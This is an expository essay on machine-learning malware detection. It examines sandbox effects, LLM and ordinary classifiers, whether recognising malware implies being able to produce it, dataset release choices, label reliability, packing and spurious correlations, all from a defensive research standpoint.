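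Classifiers also learned clues that worked only in the sandbox, and Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 of them. One was a file name containing "Spotify", which appeared in the sandbox traces of 3% of the programs, all of them malicious. The sandbox's setup, including its installed apps, seems to have caused this. On real computers, the same clue appeared only in harmless programs. Some malware also detects that it is in a sandbox and stops, which leaves a very short trace. The classifiers learned to treat short traces as a sign of malware, but on real computers short traces were no more likely to come from malware than other traces.

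The project's website reports the reverse test. Classifiers trained on traces from real computers caught only 9–10% of the malware in one sandbox's traces and about 20% in the other's, although sandbox programs are easier for classifiers trained on sandbox traces. Detection therefore depends on the difference between sandboxes and real computers as well as on the difficulty of the programs.

Kaya and colleagues tried several remedies, including training a classifier to represent traces of the same program from different machines similarly. Together, these raised the detection rate from 17% to 22% for sandbox training and from 49% to 52% for training on real computers. The test on real computers included only about 400 malicious programs, all from 2018, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they are still far above the 1% that guessing would catch at this false positive rate.

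A weak final check can still be useful. If the earlier checks stop 95% of malware and the behavior classifier catches half of the rest, the whole system catches 97.5%. However, the classifiers in this study needed the complete trace, so the malware would have finished running before they could detect it.

### Language models and ordinary classifiers

In *Fine Tuning LLMs vs Non-Generative Machine Learning Models*, Balan, Simion and Gavriluţ (2025) directly tested whether a model that can generate text detects malware better than one that can't. Working at Bitdefender, a Romanian antivirus company, they ran 136,383 files in an emulator and recorded the API calls in order. They trained the models on 96,383 of the files and tested them on the other 40,000, half malicious and half harmless.

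The three language models, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, were already general-purpose text generators. Balan and colleagues trained them further on lists of calls, prompting them to rate from 0 to 9 how likely each list was to come from malware. The correct answer depended on how many antivirus products flagged the file. The 18 other models included decision trees and small neural networks that could only classify. These 18 models received 600 yes-or-no features, most of which recorded whether two particular calls both occurred in the trace.

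| Detector | Accuracy | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, most accurate threshold | 91.02% | 99.19% | 17.13% |
| Mistral 7B, stricter threshold | 70.30% | 41.15% | 0.60% |
| Decision tree | 96.98% | 96.83% | 2.87% |
| Group of ordinary classifiers | 89.18% | 79.35% | 1.00% |

Mistral was the most accurate of the three language models, and the decision tree was the most accurate ordinary classifier. The group in the last row, which flagged a file only if every member did, caught almost twice as much malware as Mistral at its stricter threshold, with a similar false positive rate. Combining the three language models raised their best accuracy to only 92.42%.

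The language models also needed far more computing time. Each took 35 to 62 hours to train on four graphics processors, while the ordinary classifiers took seconds. The language models then took 4 to 13 seconds to classify a file, compared with tens of milliseconds for the ordinary classifiers. Balan and colleagues concluded that language models were not yet suitable for blocking malware in real time, but could serve as an additional check where speed matters less.

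The language models in the comparison were small, dated from 2023, and received different inputs from the ordinary classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show that the ability to generate text makes a detector worse. But the result agrees with Chawla and Prasad's experiment, in which boosted trees also detected malware better than a model that can write code.

Saul and colleagues tested a much stronger language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on sandbox reports. Without special training, it caught 96.2% of 500 malicious programs but wrongly flagged 8.8% of 500 harmless ones. Neurlux, an older neural network that only classifies, caught 92.5% of the malicious programs in a larger set of reports from the same collection and wrongly flagged 0.97% of the harmless ones. With 1,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files, Gemini's rates would mean 962 correct alarms and 8,800 false ones, while Neurlux's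 would mean 925 and 970.

Gemini was more useful for writing detection rules. Saul and colleagues gave it reports on 4,307 malicious programs, and it wrote 13,998 rules describing suspicious behavior. They discarded every rule that flagged any of 7,006 harmless programs or failed other checks, which left 8,648. These rules caught 94.2% of the malware in later months with a false positive rate of 1.6%. Trident, the full system, takes a majority vote among the rules, Gemini's own classification and a static classifier built from boosted trees. Trident caught 96.4% with a false positive rate of 0.03%, while the static classifier alone caught 93.6% at 0.10%. Most of the malware that the rules missed had sparse reports, often because it had evaded the sandbox or crashed.

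Gemini improved detection once the researchers had checked its rules against harmless software. Saul and colleagues suggest that its general knowledge helped. A model that has learned that Spotify is a music service, for example, is unlikely to write a rule that treats the name as a sign of malware. That is knowledge of ordinary software, and the experiment did not test whether Gemini's ability to write malicious code helped. The finished rules only search a report for particular patterns, and they can run without Gemini.

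## Can a malware classifier be turned into a source of malware?

A malware classifier can't output malware itself, because it returns only one number per file. But someone could study the numbers stored inside it, or write a second program that runs it millions of times to get scores. Whether either approach could yield malware depends on what the classifier has learned and how much work the second program must do.

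### Discriminative and generative models

Most malware classifiers are discriminative models, which learn p(label | file), the probability of each label given a file. A generative model learns p(file | label), the probability of each file given a label. As Ng and Jordan (2001) explain in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, a generative model can also classify. It weights the file's probability under each label by how common that label is, then picks the label with the highest result.

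Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of probability:

p(file | malicious) = p(malicious | file) × p(file) / p(malicious)

A discriminative model estimates only p(malicious | file), not p(file), the probability that a given file turns up at all. Suppose there are only three types of file, and a classifier's estimates for them are correct on two different computer networks.

| Type | Chance of being malicious | Share of files, network 1 | Share of malware, network 1 | Share of files, network 2 | Share of malware, network 2 |
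|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 25% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |

The same classifier is correct on both networks, although type B makes up 40% of the malware on one and never occurs on the other. Nearly all possible byte sequences, like type B on the second network, never occur as files, usually because they wouldn't be working programs, but a classifier can still give them high scores. The classifier never learns p(file), the probability of each file occurring, which contains most of what a programmer needs to know to make a file that runs.

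Developers of malware classifiers deliberately leave out a generative model. Ng and Jordan cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve a classification problem directly, without first solving a more general one. They compared naive Bayes, which is generative, with logistic regression, which is discriminative. With unlimited training data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. But under certain conditions naive Bayes gets close to its best performance with far fewer examples, because the number it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features instead of in proportion to it. Their experiments on 15 datasets supported this. In *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, Xue and Titterington doubted, based on their own experiments and simulations, that the amount of data so reliably determines which method does better. Developers of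 malware classifiers have plenty of data in any case, which favors the discriminative approach. EMBER2024, for example, has about 1,000 training files for each feature.

A detector built on a generative model can usually produce new examples as well. The naive Bayes method that Schultz and colleagues applied to malware in 2001 uses such a model. With the figures from the earlier example, sampling from its malicious class would give a list of strings that includes "*.COM" about 92% of the time and "windows" about 4% of the time. The list would not be a program, because the method only models strings.

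*Generative Malware Outbreak Detection* (Park, Gondal and colleagues, 2019) describes a more elaborate system, built at the antivirus company Trend Micro to recognize new variants of Mac malware from a single earlier sample. The software lists a program's instructions in order, keeping the type of each instruction but not the values and addresses it uses. One neural network, the encoder, compresses this list into 100 numbers, and another, the decoder, tries to rebuild the list from them. Training also makes the 100 numbers resemble random draws from a bell curve. To classify a new file, the system simplifies its 100 numbers and finds the closest match among 175 known malicious samples.

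Detection uses only the encoder, but the decoder can generate new samples. Given 100 random numbers, it would return a new list of instruction types that resembles the lists from real malware. The list would not run. For example, it might contain an instruction to call a function but not the function's address.

A generative model of complete programs would be more worrying. The language models that Kurlandski and others pretrained on programs come closer to that and may be able to write some malware. A detector's inability to produce malware therefore comes from the method its developers chose, and detectors that use other methods may be able to produce it.

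### How much of a file the features keep

Nobody can compute a malicious file from its feature vector alone, because far too many files fit the same vector. A 1-megabyte file contains 8,388,608 bits. EMBER2024's vector has 2,568 numbers, which at 32 bits each take up 82,176 bits, or about 1% as much. There are 2^8,388,608 possible files of this size but at most 2^82,176 different vectors, so the average number of files per possible vector is at least 2^8,306,432, a number with about 2.5 million digits.

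The finished classifier keeps even less. EMBER2024's classifier takes up about 4.4 million bits, counting 64 bits for each of its 32,000 leaf numbers and 31,500 cutoffs, plus 12 bits to identify the feature in each test. That is roughly half the size of a 1-megabyte file, or about 1.7 bits for each of the 2,626,000 training files, so the classifier can't contain copies of the malware it learned from.

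The counting argument has limits because it averages over all possible files, almost none of which exist. Numbering the 3.2 million files in EMBER2024 would take only 22 bits per file, so someone who already has copies of them can easily match a vector to its file. The argument also doesn't work for files smaller than about 10 kilobytes, which contain fewer bits than the vector.

Features can also reveal some of a file's traits. The first EMBER dataset included them in readable form, before their conversion to numbers. The example in *EMBER* is a file of 33,334 bytes with a timestamp from April 2013. It imports 41 operating-system functions, and its entry includes the names and sizes of its sections. A programmer could learn from such an entry what a kind of malware might be able to do, but would still have to write the instructions that do it.

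### Searching for malware with a classifier

With a perfect classifier and unlimited time, a program could also produce new malware by guessing. It would run the classifier on every possible file, from the shortest to the longest, and return the first one labeled malicious that nobody had seen before. Neither condition holds in practice, but in principle a perfect classifier is also a source of malware, which seems to support the claim that the ability to recognize malware comes with the ability to produce it.

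The simpler problem is that checking every possible file would take too long. A computer that had checked a billion files per second since the universe began, about 13.8 billion years ago, would still be working through the 12-byte files. The small program in the EMBER example is almost 3,000 times that length.

The other problem is that real classifiers give high scores to files that don't work. Their training data consist of files that people collected, and nothing in the training procedure lowers the score of a meaningless file. A file with random data at the end, a self-signed certificate and the word "crypt" repeated 31 times would meet all three conditions for the most suspicious leaf of the invented decision tree in the section on static classifiers, even if it did nothing when run. EMBER2024's software computes a partial vector for files that it can't parse, and Joyce and colleagues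 note that many malicious files don't parse correctly. A broken file may therefore look more suspicious than a working one.

Harang and Rudd (2020) released 9,919,251 malicious files with *SOREL-20M*, after altering each one so that it would not run, and suggested that researchers use the files to compare detection rates. A good detector should flag most of them even though none of them works.

Nearly all the files a blind search found would be broken and would never have been malware. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) divides plausible text into valid strings and errors, and a malware generator needs a similar division between programs that work and programs that don't. A malware classifier separates malicious files from harmless ones, and it can put a broken file in either group. A search that made small changes and kept those that raised the classifier's score would have the same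 problem. It would collect suspicious features but would need some other way to arrive at a working program.

Generative adversarial networks are the best-known case in which a classifier helps to create a generator. A generator network produces samples, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real examples. Training uses the discriminator's output to adjust the generator until its samples are hard to tell from real ones. The discriminator learns to reject broken samples because it trains on the generator's failures, which a malware classifier does not do. A malware classifier also lacks a generator, which is a separate network that needs long training of its own to produce samples.

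### What learning theory proves

Computer scientists have studied evaluating and generating as separate abilities since the 1990s. In 1994, Michael Kearns and colleagues defined two ways to learn a probability distribution. An evaluator returns the probability of a given output, and a generator produces outputs with the right frequencies. They found a case in which learning a generator is easy but learning an evaluator is infeasible. In this case, random bits pass through a small network of OR gates, which output 1 if any of their inputs is 1. Running the network produces an output immediately, but the probability of a particular output depends on how many inputs lead to it, and there is no known quick way to count them.

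Naor (1996) showed in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* that for some distributions, a learner can efficiently find an evaluator, but finding a generator that comes close to the distribution is infeasible. An evaluator for malicious files would provide p(file | malicious), which ordinary classifiers do not, but even that would not always be enough to produce examples.

Being able to recognize something doesn't always mean being able to produce it. For example, anyone with a software publisher's public key can check its digital signatures, but only the holder of the private key can make them, as long as the signature scheme is secure. Writing malware is feasible, and programmers do it all the time. A malware classifier can't produce malware because it never learned how, which is a weaker barrier than the one that prevents people from forging signatures.

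*Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) compares learning to generate with learning to predict. The setting can be described as a game in which one set of numbers is secretly chosen from a known collection of sets. A predictor is told whether certain numbers belong to the secret set and must then decide whether others do. A generator sees only members of the set, one at a time, and must name a new member without ever being told whether its answers are right. Li and colleagues call a collection "uniformly generatable" if some fixed number of different examples is always enough for the generator to stop making mistakes, whichever set is the secret one.

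In one example, every set contains 0 and all the negative whole numbers, plus any finite selection of positive ones. A generator can always produce a new member by naming another negative number. Reliable prediction is impossible, because learning that 3 and 17 belong to the set gives no information about 18, and a predictor can only guess about positive numbers it hasn't been told about.

A second example has the opposite result. It divides the positive whole numbers into blocks, each one number longer than the last: 1, then 2–3, then 4–6, then 7–10, and so on. Each set in the collection consists of one block plus either all the negative even numbers or all the negative odd numbers. A predictor can guess that no positive number is in the set until it is wrong once, which reveals the block. The first negative number whose label it learns shows whether the set contains the negative evens or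 the negative odds, so the predictor makes at most two mistakes.

The generator does worse on these sets. If the secret set contains the block of 1,000 numbers, an opponent could show the generator all 1,000 first. The generator would then have to name a negative number, with no evidence about whether −2 or −3 belongs. Whatever fixed number of examples the generator is allowed, some block is longer, so the same problem can still arise after it has seen that many.

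A generator can still succeed eventually. With this secret set, any 1,001 different examples must include a negative number, which reveals the answer. Li and colleagues prove that for any collection whose sets can be put in a numbered list, some generator will eventually stop making mistakes, but the number of examples it needs depends on the secret set. Their theorem therefore shows that easy prediction doesn't guarantee generation from a fixed number of examples.

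Generation can also fail completely. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a case where the secret set may be any infinite set of positive whole numbers. An opponent always shows a number larger than every number the generator has named so far. The secret set is exactly the numbers shown, so the generator never names a correct new one. Prediction is also unreliable in this case, so this example doesn't show that recognition is possible without production.

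A construction by Li and colleagues uses a classifier's training procedure to generate new members of a set. It assumes the procedure can always find the set in a given collection that best fits any labeled examples. The generator labels everything it has seen as a member, labels one new candidate as a non-member, and runs the procedure. If no set in the collection fits these labels without an error, the candidate must be a member, and the generator can output it. Li and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, with the fitting procedure as the discriminator. The construction requires a search through every possible candidate, and it only works if the true set is in the collection. Nobody has a collection of rules that is known to include the correct definition of malware, and LightGBM does not always find the best fit.

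The theory differs from the malware case in other ways too. It puts no limit on computing time and assumes that every set is infinite. It also counts any new member as a success, so a trivially altered copy of a known malicious program would qualify, while an attacker wants a program that does a particular job. The theorem concerns what a learner can work out from examples, whereas an attacker with a finished classifier would want to know what they could extract from it. Still, the counterexamples rule out a general mathematical argument that learning to sort things always brings an equal ability to make them.

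### What dataset makers chose to release

People who publish malware datasets have to decide what an attacker could use. *EMBER* lists several reasons for releasing features instead of files. Copyright often protects harmless programs, and VirusTotal does not allow its customers to share the files or antivirus results they get from it. Malicious files are also risky to give to people outside the security field, who may not know to take precautions such as running them only in a sandbox. This safety concern was mainly about accidents, since attackers could already get malicious files from public collections.

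The decision made research harder because anyone who wanted to test new kinds of features, or to train a network such as MalConv on raw bytes, had to get the original files elsewhere. The dataset included a hash of each file, a fingerprint computed from its contents, so that researchers with access to a collection could find the right ones. Joyce and colleagues followed the same policy for EMBER2024. They report that schools and universities use the original dataset and still ask for the harmless files, which the team cannot legally provide. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025) describes withholding files as common and attributes it to fear of legal liability for publishing malicious samples.

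According to *EMBER*, the developers of an earlier detector called PE-Miner kept many of its 189 features secret, in some cases because they considered them sensitive.

SOREL-20M went further than EMBER by including malicious files as well as features. The antivirus company Sophos and the security firm ReversingLabs released it in December 2020, with features for nearly 20 million Windows programs. The malicious files had two header fields set to zero, which stops Windows from running them but leaves their instructions in place. Harang and Rudd withheld the harmless files because of possible intellectual property claims.

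Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) argues that restoring its disabled malware files would take knowledge, skill and time, and that attackers have easier and cheaper sources of malware. Sophos had collected the samples between January 2017 and April 2019, so they had already circulated for some time. Sophos AI expected that antivirus products would recognize the vast majority and that the attackers' servers the programs contact were already offline. It admitted that a skilled attacker might still learn techniques from the files or use parts of them in new tools, but judged that they would be much more useful to defenders. It also argued that public attack tools help defenders understand and anticipate attacks.

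Sophos AI wanted to release the data when it made these predictions, and it did not report a test of how hard the files are to restore. The argument about easier sources is the strongest, because it holds even if restoring a file is simple. Other researchers have since used the collection as intended. *Binary-30K* (2025), a dataset for training neural networks on program files, includes 365 of the SOREL-20M samples, and its users can study them without running any malware.

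EMBER was released with one trained classifier, SOREL-20M with 10 and EMBER2024 with 14. When Sophos AI addressed the risk from attackers, it discussed only the malware files. Specialists who thought carefully about the risk of releasing malware evidently did not see the classifiers as a comparable source of it, although none reported trying to extract anything from one.

### Using a detector to test malware

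A classifier can still help an attacker who already has working malware, because the attacker can check whether the classifier flags a program before using it. EMBER's developers listed research on attacks of this general kind among the expected uses for their dataset. Joyce and colleagues later used a language model to sort papers that cited the dataset by topic, and 18.1% were about offensive work such as evading malware detectors. Releasing a classifier therefore carries some risk, even though the classifier can't write software.

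The risk does not depend on the classifier being able to produce malware, however. The attacker learns only how a finished program scores, and has to supply the program and keep it working through any changes. A signature scanner, which may contain only a list of patterns, offers similar help, as does any antivirus product an attacker can buy and install.

A classifier may be more useful to an attacker who also has a language model that can write and revise code, which could do much of the work that would otherwise require a skilled programmer. The two together could be more dangerous than the language model alone. The ability to write the program would still come from the language model, since the classifier would only return scores.

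## Does the classifier understand attacks, or borrow its knowledge from labels and surface clues?

One could defend the claim that detecting attacks requires the ability to produce them by arguing that the classifier relies on the offensive skill of the analysts whose judgments went into its labels. That argument depends on where the labels come from and which file properties the classifier uses to predict them.

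### Where the labels come from

Joyce and colleagues collected VirusTotal's results for each file in EMBER2024 within a day of its first appearance and again at least 90 days later. They labeled a file malicious if five or more unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and harmless if none flagged it in a rescan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded files that met neither condition.

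The delay matters because products change their verdicts. The 6,315 malicious files that every product missed at first would have looked harmless on the day they appeared.

VirusTotal scans files with about 70 products, which use signatures, heuristics and machine learning. Analysts usually write the signatures, heuristics are general rules about suspicious properties, and machine learning products reflect the labels in their training data. Those labels may themselves come from VirusTotal, so part of the verdict on a new file can come from classifiers that learned from the verdicts of older products.

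Labels for malware families are less stable than labels for malware in general. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, collected 239,417 malicious programs and used antivirus results to assign each one to a family. When they fetched new results 54 days after collection ended, 9.7% of the programs had changed family.

### Shared mistakes

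According to *Maat* (2020), researchers' thresholds for calling a file malicious are subjective, and a threshold that works now may stop working when VirusTotal changes its list of antivirus products. The products also often disagree, as Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*, which surveys 115 papers that use VirusTotal.

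Requiring five products to flag a file, instead of one, removes most random mistakes. If 70 products each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, and their mistakes are independent, at least one product will flag about half of all harmless files, but five or more will flag only about 0.07%. *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) shows a similar effect in real results from up to 59 products. At least one product flagged 94 harmless programs in one test set and 105 in another, around 10% of each, but only 11 programs across both sets were flagged by more than five products.

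The calculation fails if products copy each other. If ten of the 70 use the same company's engine, each of that engine's mistakes produces ten flags, and at least 1% of harmless files get the wrong label, about 14 times as many as before. Joyce and colleagues therefore treated products as related if one licenses the other's engine, their companies have merged, or they have a public agreement to share data. Undisclosed relationships could still affect the labels.

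Antivirus products from unrelated companies can also make the same mistake for the same reason. Malware authors use packers, tools that compress or encrypt a program and add code to restore it when it runs, and software companies use them too, to protect against copying. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with the commercial packer Themida and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Of these, 564 were each flagged as malicious by more than ten products.

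Under a five-product rule, most of these ordinary Windows programs would probably enter a dataset as malware. A classifier trained on that dataset would learn to flag packed programs. If an antivirus company then used that classifier in a product, the product's verdicts would help label the next dataset, a cycle Aghakhani and colleagues call an "endless loop".

The labels are much better on ordinary files. Aghakhani and colleagues sent 56,411 files from the original EMBER dataset to an antivirus company's sandbox, which classified them partly by what they did when run. Its verdicts matched the EMBER labels for 55,312 files, about 98%. The sandbox and the labels may share some errors, but the match is good evidence that most labels are right. Mistakes about packed software matter because they are systematic, so a classifier can learn them as if they were facts about malware.

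Discarding the ambiguous files makes the remaining labels more reliable but the test easier. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) advises researchers never to remove files with uncertain labels from test data, because a classifier in everyday use has to score them too. EMBER2024's detection rate of about 94% therefore applies only to files on which the antivirus products eventually gave a clear result.

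### What the classifier gets from the experts

Some labels come from people who know a lot about attacks. An analyst who spends ten hours working out how a program encrypts a victim's documents has learned much of what it would take to write a similar one. But analysts usually start with a finished program and need to find out only whether it is harmful and how to recognize it again, which takes less knowledge than building one that works.

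Other labels require less knowledge. A person whose documents have been locked by ransomware can tell that it was malicious without knowing how to program. Labeling harmless files can be even simpler. Dambra and colleagues installed software from Chocolatey, a collection whose moderators review each package, and kept the 16,611 programs that no more than three antivirus products flagged.

Each label passes on only one bit of what the experts know, whether the file is malicious or harmless, so the 2,626,000 labels in EMBER2024's training set amount to about 328 kilobytes. Even if an analyst had spent ten hours on every file, the classifier would receive only the final answers. The rest of its information comes from the files themselves, many of which were written by attackers. In that sense every malware detector depends on people who can produce malware, since without them there would be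 nothing to detect, but their work only exposes the classifier to examples.

Experts can also pass on knowledge by choosing which features to measure, but MalConv detects malware from raw bytes without hand-picked features. Once training ends, a classifier no longer needs the people who labeled its data, so EMBER2024's classifier would still give each file the same score if VirusTotal closed.

The existence proof therefore holds for the model but is weaker for the whole organization. Some analysts at an antivirus company could probably write malware, so the company's success doesn't show whether detection requires that skill. Testing this would require comparing labels from analysts who can write malware with labels from analysts who can't.

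### Detection from 328 bytes

The objection also assumes that a classifier absorbs the analysts' understanding of attacks from their labels. Research suggests that classifiers often match the labels in much simpler ways.

In *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017) gave a neural network only 328 bytes from the headers of each Windows program. These bytes contain settings for loading the program but not its instructions or the names of the functions it imports. They trained the network on 400,000 files from an industry partner. The table compares its accuracy with that of an earlier classifier that used byte sequences from the whole file. Both figures weight malicious and harmless files equally when a test set contains both.

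| Test files | Network using 328 bytes | Byte sequences from the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Files from the same partner | 83.7% | 94.5% |
| VirusShare malware and Microsoft programs | 90.8% | 87.3% |
| Malware from another public collection | 89.9% | 81.1% |

The network did better on two of the three collections, although Raff and colleagues considered the partner's files the most realistic. To see which header fields mattered, they trained a model made of decision trees. Its most important field recorded whether the file was a library for other programs to use. The next most important were the size of the digital certificate table and a setting for use on remote-desktop servers. These fields describe how someone built the file, and knowing them would barely help anyone write an attack.

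Header fields can also mislead a classifier. The tree model scored 99.1% when Raff and colleagues trained and tested it on VirusShare malware and mostly Microsoft programs, but only 69.9% on the partner's files. The byte-sequence study from the year before had the same problem with Microsoft's programs.

### What a deeper network responds to

In *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, Coull and Gardner (2019) looked for more meaningful clues in networks with more layers than MalConv. Working at the security company FireEye, they trained the networks on the first 100 kilobytes of each of up to 15.62 million files. They examined six files from three ransomware attacks with SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input raised or lowered the score.

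For the networks, one of the strongest signs of malware in the worm that spread the WannaCry ransomware was a checksum of zero. A checksum is a number calculated from a file's contents so that software can detect damage. A wrong checksum does no harm, but it is common in malware. The networks also responded to missing digital signatures, the names of imported functions and a second program embedded in the file.

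One clue that lowered the score was the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's software for building programs adds to a file. Coull and Gardner suspect it helps the classifier because a fair amount of malware is built with other companies' tools.

Some filters in the networks' first layers detected instructions that pass values to a function and then call it, and others detected pieces of names such as CryptEncrypt, a Windows function for encrypting data. But the networks could not connect a function's name to the place where the program calls it, or determine whether the program calls it at all. The instruction patterns were also not among the clues that most affected the final score.

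Coull and Gardner conclude that a deep network can find features much like those experts choose. They contrast this with another team's study of MalConv, in which nearly all of the most influential clues were in the headers and most had little meaning. Six files are a small sample, though, and some of the features experts choose, such as wrong checksums and missing signatures, are also surface clues. A network can use the same features as an expert without having the expert's knowledge of why malware looks that way.

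### What packing hides and what it leaves

Packing is a good test of what static classifiers rely on, because it changes a file's appearance but is meant to preserve its behavior. Aghakhani and colleagues gathered 50,724 Windows programs, including 12,647 packed harmless ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They also ran the programs through nine available packers to get both harmless and malicious files from each. The results below are for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

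| Training files | Test files | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packed malware and unpacked harmless programs | Packed harmless programs | 23.4% wrongly flagged |
| Harmless programs from four packers, malware from the other five | The same packers with the roles reversed | At most 12.6% classified correctly |
| Harmless programs and malware from eight packers | Harmless programs from the ninth packer | 5% to 83% wrongly flagged, depending on the packer |

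In the second row, guessing would have been right half the time. The classifier did far worse because it had learned to recognize the packers and labeled a file by its packer, whether or not the program inside was malicious.

When harmless and malicious programs were packed with the same packers, the classifier did much better than Aghakhani and colleagues expected. In tests on one packer at a time, it wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 9.9% of harmless programs and missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of malicious ones. Packers leave parts of the original file unchanged, and those parts can help the classifier sort the files. For example, about 39% of the harmless programs in the original collection contained traces of a CAB archive, a format for compressed files, compared with about 4% of the malicious ones. These traces have nothing to do with what malware does.

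Aghakhani and colleagues also tested their own packer, which encrypts the whole program. The classifier was still 72.67% accurate, mainly because harmless programs in their collection tended to be larger. When they removed file size and overall entropy and chose features from a balanced set of files, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

Commercial detectors had similar trouble. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs from each packer to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six products that reportedly use machine learning and only static analysis. The false positive rates ranged from 67% to 92%. One product flagged 81.5% of the harmless programs packed with PELock and 81.7% of the malicious ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. These products may have changed since then.

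Dambra and colleagues later found less reason to worry about packing. They trained random forests on 67,000 malicious programs, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 harmless ones. A family's share of packed files had almost no correlation with its detection rate (0.015), which suggests that packing didn't make malware harder to detect. But the test counted only packers that existing tools could identify. It also compared malware families only with each other, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would flag harmless packed programs. The two studies are compatible, because a classifier can detect packed malware well and still mistake harmless packed programs for malware.

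Byte sequences accounted for 51% of the importance of all static features in Dambra and colleagues' classifier, and for 62% on packed files. Dambra and colleagues suggest that these sequences may act like signatures. Header fields accounted for less than 1%, so although a classifier can work from headers alone, it does not need to when it has other clues.

Some of the clues from running programs did relate to attacks. In a classifier that used both static and behavioral features, changes to the Windows registry were the second most important group. Dambra and colleagues explain that malware often changes registry settings to start itself automatically or to disable security features, which harmless programs rarely need to do. They also cite research showing that expert analysts prefer behavioral clues, while classifiers rely more on static ones, partly because static clues are almost never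 missing.

### Clues from the data collection

A classifier can also learn clues that come from how researchers gathered the files. Arp and colleagues call these spurious correlations: patterns that separate the classes in a dataset but have nothing to do with the security problem. They demonstrated the effect with Android apps. In a large public collection, about 80% of apps came from Google's Play store, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products came from Chinese app stores. Researchers who sample from this collection without checking where the apps came from will therefore tend to get malicious and harmless apps from different stores.

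Arp and colleagues trained two existing types of detector on 10,000 harmless apps from the Play store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from the Play store. The better detector, DREBIN, caught 96.4% of the malware in the first experiment but only 84.6% in the second. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the Play store's web address, which suggests that the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

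Similar problems affect programs that look for vulnerable source code. In a dataset of 39,757 pieces of code, Arp and colleagues found that certain memory buffer sizes seemed to occur only in vulnerable code or only in safe code. The neural network VulDeePecker relied on such clues, and a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reported that a simple classifier can score highly on this kind of task using only word counts. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system can analyze a program for flaws.

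These problems are common in the field. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten kinds of mistake and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data were at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem.

### Does this count as recognition?

Recognizing attacks requires clues that keep working on other files, but those clues don't have to explain why a file is harmful. The classifier that had learned to tell packers apart didn't meet this requirement, since it was wrong about almost every file once the packers switched roles. The header network has a better claim to recognizing attacks, since it classified between 84% and 91% of files correctly on three collections, two of them from sources it had not trained on.

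If a network can detect most malware from 328 bytes of loading information, recognition can require very little knowledge of attacks. This strengthens the existence proof, because a certificate table or a zero checksum contains almost nothing that would help someone write malware. But relying on these clues makes recognition fragile, since they are only associated with malware and a malicious file may lack them. Dambra and colleagues' static classifier caught only 40% of the files in one virus family, probably because viruses usually attach their code to ordinary programs, so much of the infected file looks harmless.

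## What does a classifier miss, and would offensive skill help?

A classifier that relies on surface clues will miss malware that lacks them. If people who can write attacks would catch those files, the ability to produce attacks would matter for the hardest cases, even though a classifier can recognize most malware without it. But a classifier can also miss a file because it was trained on too few similar ones, in which case it needs more data.

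### Malware that every antivirus product missed

EMBER2024 includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product initially missed. Joyce and colleagues kept these files out of the training set and mixed them with the 303,000 harmless test files. The classifier's PR AUC was 0.5722 on this mix, compared with 0.9971 on the ordinary test set.

The drop in PR AUC looks larger than it is because malicious files are much rarer in the challenge test. They make up about 2% of its files, compared with half of the ordinary test files, so guessing would give a PR AUC of 0.02 on the challenge test and 0.5 on the ordinary one. The classifier would also score lower on ordinary malware if it were this rare. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches 94.48% of ordinary malware, and 99% of its alarms on the balanced test set are correct. With only 6,315 ordinary malicious files, it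 would raise 5,966 correct alarms and 3,030 false ones, so 66% of its alarms would be correct.

ROC AUC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the proportion of malicious files. It falls from 0.9969 on the ordinary test to 0.9542 on the challenge test. This means a random harmless file scores higher than a random malicious one 4.6% of the time in the challenge test, about 15 times as often as in the ordinary test. The classifier still ranks the challenge files far better than chance. Results also vary by format, with classifiers trained on a single format having a PR AUC of 0.85 for .NET programs and 0.47 for 64-bit Windows programs.

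Antivirus companies employ analysts who know a great deal about attacks, and their products still caught none of these files at first. The challenge set contains only files that the products missed, so this doesn't show that the classifier is better than the products. The classifier may also have trained on relatives of a challenge file that appeared months after it, because the challenge files come from all 64 weeks of collection and the training files from the first 52. The set does show that companies with expert analysts can still miss new malware on its first day. Joyce and colleagues explain that such files can go undetected until the companies update their products with new signatures, which requires information about the files themselves.

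Some malware may be harder still. If every product still missed a malicious file when VirusTotal scanned it again, EMBER2024 would label it harmless.

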